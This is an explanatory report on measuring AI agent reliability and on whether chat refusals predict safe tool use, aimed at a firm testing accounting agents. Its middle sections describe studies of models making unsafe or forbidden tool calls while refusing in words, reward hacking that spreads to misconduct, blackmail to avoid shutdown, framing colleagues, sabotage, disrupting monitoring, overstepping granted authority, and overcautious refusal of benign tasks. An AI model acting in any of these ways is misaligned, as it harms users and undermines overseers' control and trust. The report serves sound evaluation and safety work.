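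Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this difference for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, five times each. If $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, consistency is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

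With many runs, the first agent in the example would score 1 and the second 0.36. An agent that always fails would also score 1, so the consistency score is useful only alongside accuracy.

Consistency was low for all the models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models know more ways to attempt a task. Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but an overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and how well a model predicts its own success, improved only slightly. Many models did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. The study used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and a different harness might make the same models more reliable.

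### From a shortlist to a test

The firm can use published scores to shorten the list of candidates and then test the rest on its own work.

1. It collects scores from several benchmarks, preferably including some that resemble office work, and drops models that are far behind on nearly all of them. It keeps a model with modest exam scores if its agentic scores are strong.
2. It gives the remaining two or three models the same tasks in the same harness, with a fresh copy of the accounts for every run.
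3. It runs each task about five times and reports both the average success rate and the share of tasks that succeed every time. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) also uses five runs and leaves out those that fail for outside reasons, such as exhausted credit.
4. It compares the models task by task, because some tasks are harder than others for every model.

A small test can easily pick the wrong agent. If one agent succeeds 80% of the time and another 90%, and each has 20 runs, the worse agent will do at least as well as the better one about a quarter of the time. The number of runs each agent needs for a reliable comparison is roughly

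$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.25}{0.01} \approx 196$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one. A firm may not need such strong evidence.

| What the firm wants to know | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Which of two agents to choose, with a 95% chance of picking the better one | About 68 each |
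| Whether one agent falls short of a required 90%, if its true rate is 80% | About 86 |
| Whether the two agents really differ | About 196 each |

These figures assume that every run is independent, but repeated runs of one task tend to have the same result. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, five runs of each of 40 tasks provide as much information about average success as 67 independent runs ($200/(1 + 4 \times 0.5)$). To estimate the average, the firm should add new tasks rather than more repeats, which mainly measure consistency.

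Testing two agents on the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed to tell their success rates apart. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks where the two agents get different results. If they differ on 15% of tasks, about 115 shared tasks are enough to distinguish an 80% success rate from a 90% one.

For the supplier task, the firm can get this many cases by testing agents on single duplicates, invoices and changes of bank details. It should also run a few long batches, because an agent that handles single cases well may still lose track over three days. If two agents still perform too similarly to separate, the firm can choose the cheaper one.

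## Using chat safety results to predict what an agent will do

Two agents that do the migration equally well may behave differently when someone makes an improper request. Suppose an employee tells the agent to replace Harlow Printing's bank account with one from an unverified email, without the approval the firm requires. In a chat, a model may explain that this looks like payment fraud and decline to help. The firm needs to know whether the same model will leave the account unchanged when it has a command for editing bank details.

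Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and most safety tests measure those refusals in text. Several studies in 2026 examined whether good conduct in text carries over to actions, with mixed results.

### One request, with and without tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It uses 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, grouped into sets of three versions of the same underlying request. In the first version, the model can only reply in text. In the second, it also has five tools, such as one that makes a bank transfer. The third version adds pressure to comply. Half the sets are harmful and half benign, so each model receives 384 harmful requests.

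A program checks each tool call against 20 fixed rules. For example, it flags a call that asks for protected health data or leaves a required approval number blank. The rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of the benign runs with tools, so false alarms are rare.

Let $T_R$ be the set of harmful requests that a model refused in chat. The main measure, conditioned divergence, is the share of these that led to an unsafe call once the model had tools:

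$$\Delta = \frac{|\{t \in T_R : \text{unsafe}(t)\}|}{|T_R|}$$

Qwen3-14B refused 75.3% of the 384 harmful requests in chat, or about 289. With tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, so $\Delta$ is 52%. For the five models tested, $\Delta$ ranged from 10% to 52% without added pressure. The last column below, calculated from the published rates, gives the corresponding share for requests the model had not refused in chat.

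| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Unsafe call without a chat refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A chat refusal therefore helps somewhat to predict what an agent will do. When the models refuse in chat, the risk of an unsafe call is lower by about half for Llama and Gemma, but by only about a sixth for Qwen. Chat refusal rates are a poor basis for comparing models, however, since Qwen and Llama refused equally often in chat but Qwen made more than twice as many unsafe calls.

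Command R's low figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because the model seems to use tools infrequently in general. It called a tool on 40% of benign requests, compared with 83% for Llama. It did so on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe.

Safety reminders in the models' instructions lowered $\Delta$ in all five models. It fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma but was still 39% for Qwen, down from 63%. Added pressure raised $\Delta$ to 66% for Qwen and had less effect on the other models.

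The versions with tools also mention particular tools, and this difference in wording may explain some of the gap. Chance may explain some of it too, because the study compares one reply with one run, and a model that refuses a request once in chat might comply if asked again. The software recorded the tool calls without carrying them out, so the results don't show what damage they would have done. Gupta and colleagues tested no frontier model, so the size of the gap in the models a firm would normally use is unknown.

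### Refusing in words while making the call

Cartagena and Teixeira did test frontier models earlier, though in a different way, in *Mind the GAP* (February 2026). They gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, harmful requests in six regulated fields, and scored both the reply and the tool calls from each run. Among 17,420 runs, they looked for cases where the model made a forbidden call but refused in its final reply.

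Even when the models were instructed to check that every action was authorised, 219 runs fit this description, or about 5% of the runs with harmful requests under those instructions. All six models had some. The definition excludes replies that reveal personal data, so an agent that opened a confidential record but then declined to share the contents would count. That is a smaller harm than disclosure. But if the agent has already run a command that changes a bank account, declining afterwards does not prevent the harm.

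With neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. Most of Claude's lead came from the 74% of runs in which it used no tools. In runs with at least one call, all six models performed similarly, avoiding forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Claude's caution did not make it useless, at least on these tests. On 648 legitimate requests, it never made a forbidden call, whereas DeepSeek V3.2 made one 14% of the time.

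The instruction to check authorisation raised the share of safe runs for every model, from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude. All six models now have successors, so these rates are out of date as estimates of how current models behave.

### A refusal signal inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gap inside their five models. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Earlier research by Andy Arditi and others found that refusal in chat depends largely on one direction in the space of these numbers. To find it, researchers subtract the average for benign prompts from the average for harmful ones:

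$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{benign}} \rVert}$$

Suppose the list has only two numbers, with an average of (4, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for benign ones. The refusal direction is then (1, 0), and the strength of the refusal signal is the first number. If the chat version of a request produces (3.5, 2) and the tool version produces (2, 5), the signal falls from 3.5 to 2.

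In four of the five real models, the signal was significantly weaker when the model had tools. A weak signal also predicted unsafe calls in all five. If we randomly pick one run with an unsafe call and one without, the unsafe run has the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

To test whether the weak signal causes the unsafe calls, Gupta and colleagues restored it to its value in the chat version. In the example, this changes (2, 5) to (3.5, 5). Restoring the signal removed 13% of unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen and 34% in Command R. It removed 90% in Gemma, but Gemma had made few unsafe calls to begin with. Most of the improvement came from models making no call at all. When they still made a call, it was unsafe 80% to 96% of the time.

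The second number in the example suggests one reason the repair is incomplete. Having tools may change other parts of the model's activity, and restoring one value doesn't undo those changes. Refusal may also depend on other layers or other points in the text. In some models, the direction itself may not be a reliable guide to refusal. Removing it should make a model refuse less in chat, but when it was removed from Qwen, refusals rose from 78% to 94%.

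The signal is too crude to use as a control. Strengthening it as far as possible without making Qwen produce garbled text cut unsafe calls from 54% to 24%, but also cut benign tool use from 66% to 48%. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) shifted the internal activity of seven other small models along a similar direction, with inconsistent results. Tool calls on harmful requests fell by 71 percentage points in one model and rose by 12 in another. The signal may be more useful for monitoring, though a firm that rents a commercial model can't access the model's internal activity.

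### Models that learned to cheat in training

An agent can also misbehave without being asked to. One possible cause is reward hacking, earning reward in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied its effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model knowledge of possible cheats, either in its instructions or through invented documents, then used reinforcement learning on coding exercises from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, and afterwards it also misbehaved in tests unrelated to coding exercises.

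Safety training on ordinary chat prompts led to good behavior in chat tests, but misconduct persisted in agentic tests. This is the most worrying pattern for a buyer, because someone who ran only the chat tests would conclude that the training had solved the problem.

Outsiders can't check the original experiment because they don't have Claude's weights or Anthropic's exercises. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) therefore repeats it with open models. The team, at the UK AI Security Institute, made programming exercises that a model could pass without solving. In one version, they used about 70,000 invented documents to teach the models about the flaws in the exercises.

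Both Olmo models learned cheating from the documents, but neither of OpenAI's two open models did. In four runs with Olmo models, the misconduct rate was between 1.5% and 7.5% on two sets of questions, but between 15% and 65% in a scenario called "Frame Colleague". The run with 65% had an overall score of only 12.8%, so an average over many tests can hide one serious weakness.

When tested, models disrupted monitoring only 4% to 15% of the time, so the contrast isn't simply between talk and action. In the smaller Olmo model, the same training without exploitable flaws also slightly increased misconduct, so the effect of cheating is less certain there.

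One remedy for this problem is inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that exploiting the flaw is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as breaking rules. Golechha and colleagues also tried it, but later agreed in a comment that misconduct was too rare and the margins of error too wide to say much about its effect.

### When training on text improves actions

Two other studies provide evidence against the idea, which the results so far might suggest, that agents need safety training on actions rather than text.

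Nawal and colleagues trained their seven models, which have 3 to 12 billion weights, to refuse 80 harmful requests in plain text. They also trained them on 80 ordinary requests with helpful answers but no tool calls. They then tested the models on 296 other harmful requests, each with a web address that the model could open using a tool.

In three models, the training reduced tool calls on harmful requests by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, while the models still used the tool on at least 94.9% of benign requests. Results for the other four were unclear because one became noticeably less willing to use the tool for benign requests, two stopped using it for them altogether, and one produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Each model was trained this way only once, and the tool could only read pages, so the study shows that refusals can carry over to tool use but not how often they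 do.

It also shows why counting calls isn't enough. Before this training, Mistral 7B opened the page for only 8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven. But when it didn't open the page, it gave a harmful answer anyway 64.5% of the time.

The strongest evidence that text can improve actions comes from Anthropic. In a 2025 experiment, models acted as email agents in invented companies, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic had deliberately removed the ethical ways for a model to reach its goal. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

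Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training, which then consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured its average misconduct in three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misconduct |
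|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Chats in which it advises a user facing an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

(The report's introduction gives zero for the last row, but a later comparison implies about 1%.)

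In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the model takes no actions. These chats still worked as well as 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test, and they improved results on a broader automated audit more than that text did. The results depended on the quality of the advice. Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles Anthropic has set out for it, and without that step misconduct was 19%.

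In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues gave some chat exercises more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools, though the tools were of no use in the exercises. Mixing these exercises with the plain ones improved results in the agentic scenarios by a small but significant amount. In a separate test, invented documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

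The shorter web version of Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. A perfect score on one test doesn't guarantee safe behaviour elsewhere, and Anthropic concedes that its audits can't yet rule out catastrophic actions by an agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on similar scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Opus 4.5. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

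This is consistent with the experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Kutasov and colleagues worked with models whose safety training had gaps, whereas MacDiarmid's model had learned to cheat. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not prevent that learning. The chats also had different content. Examples of refusal show a model what to decline, while advice with reasons may teach it a principle that it can apply to its own actions. Kutasov and colleagues favour that explanation but say they don't fully understand why the methods work. Their evidence all comes from Anthropic's own models, mostly small and mid-sized ones.

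### Can a model's weights hold this kind of safety?

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that training is the wrong place to look. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful whoever asks for them, so a model can learn to recognise them from the text. The harm in a command such as "delete supplier 212" depends on whether the user had the authority to order it, and the command looks the same either way. If $\text{auth}(a)$ is the authority that an action uses and $A$ is the authority the user granted, the agent has gone too far when

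$$\text{auth}(a) \not\subseteq A$$

The usual safety score measures whether a model refuses harmful requests and complies with benign ones. Li and Zhao point out that such a score can't detect an agent that does a permitted task with too much power. Suppose the firm asks an agent to correct Harlow's address, and the agent does so with a command that rewrites all 400 supplier records. The agent still gets a full score because it complied with a benign request.

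They propose scoring three things separately: whether the agent did what the user wanted, whether it stayed within its authority, and whether it ignored instructions from people with no right to give them. In earlier work they cite, the best model chose a skill that was wrong or more powerful than necessary in over a third of ordinary requests. One reason is that broad commands often need fewer details. For example, a command to edit all suppliers doesn't need the ID number that editing one supplier requires.

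From this they conclude that no training can build safe action into a model's weights, and that software outside the model must enforce the limits. The central point of the argument is sound. Suppose many situations look identical to the agent, but the employee has permission in only 90% of them. An agent that always acts oversteps 10% of the time, and one that always refuses fails to do legitimate work 90% of the time. Training can move the agent between these extremes, but it can't supply the missing fact of whether the employee has permission.

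The agent can also ask the bookkeeper or look up the approval. Training can teach it to do that, just as it can teach it to prefer the narrower of two commands. The agent can often see what it is authorised to do, too, because the firm can write the agent's permissions into the context window. Cartagena and Teixeira's results suggest that models can use such instructions, since just telling them to check authorisation made all six models safer. The training results from Nawal and Kutasov also count against the claim that training on inputs and outputs can teach only surface patterns, though neither study tested whether a model respects limits that vary from user to user.

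Li and Zhao's claim that safety training can do harm is better supported. In another of their studies, models trained to resist malicious instructions failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of benign tasks, compared with 3% for the model without that training. The models in Nawal's study that stopped using their tool are a similar case. These results come from particular training methods, and Kutasov's more successful methods show that the damage can be avoided.

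Enforcing limits outside the model also helps, because a block works even when the model's judgement fails. Cartagena and Teixeira ran some of their tests with software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from results. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as without it, but with neutral instructions, the share of runs that leaked personal data fell by 6 to 31 percentage points. However, software can enforce only the limits that somebody has written down, and Li and Zhao list how to write them for open-ended tasks as an unsolved problem. A firm that has written down its limits can also give them to the model, so that the model triggers the block less often.

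### Matching each question with an action

The supplier firm can measure the gap for its own agent before giving it access to real accounts.

1. The tester writes 60 requests that the agent should not carry out without approval, such as changing a bank account or deleting invoices. Each has a benign twin that differs only in that the approval exists and the agent can find it.
2. The agent gets every request in four versions, as a question or as an instruction, and with or without tools. If unsafe behaviour appears only when the agent has tools, the wording can't be responsible.
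3. The agent works in a test copy with invented bank details and no connection to real payments or email. The tester repeats each version several times, including the chat version, to see how often the answer changes by chance.
4. A program compares the accounts before and after each run and records every forbidden command the agent attempted, including those the harness blocked.
5. The tester counts the requests that the agent refused in chat but acted on with tools, and the approved requests that it completed.

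Three agents might produce these invented results:

| Agent | Refused in chat, out of 60 | Of those, forbidden action with tools | Approved requests completed, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57 | 9 | 58 |
| B | 48 | 1 | 55 |
| C | 58 | 0 | 11 |

The firm would reject B if it looked only at the chat results, even though B is probably the best choice. The zero for C means little, because C hardly acts even with approval. The tester should also check what B did with the 12 requests it did not refuse in chat, since the third column leaves them out.

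Finding no failures in a small test is weak evidence in any case. If an agent makes no forbidden change in $n$ independent trials, its true rate of forbidden changes could be as high as about $3/n$, or roughly 5% for 58 trials. At that rate, an agent that received 40 such requests during the migration would have an 87% chance of making at least one forbidden change ($1 - 0.95^{40}$). The firm would need about 300 different requests without a failure to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%.

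Short tests also can't show whether an agent respects its limits over three days, while its permissions change and the harness compacts its context. Testers can build these changes into a long run.

| Event during the run | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| On Monday, the bookkeeper allows merges for suppliers from A to H only | Stop at H, even after compaction |
| On Tuesday, she withdraws the permission | Stop merging, and correct any note that still allows it |
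| A command limited to one supplier fails, but one that affects all suppliers would work | Report the problem or ask |
| The agent hands some records to a sub-agent | Pass on the limits along with the work |

If the agent oversteps, the tester repeats the run from a saved copy and restates the limit just before the critical step. If the agent now stays within the limit, it had probably lost track of it, and the memory tests described earlier can show where. If it oversteps again, the tester asks it what it is allowed to do. A correct answer points to the gap between what the agent says it would do and what it does, and more reminders are unlikely to help. The harness should then require the bookkeeper's approval before running that command.
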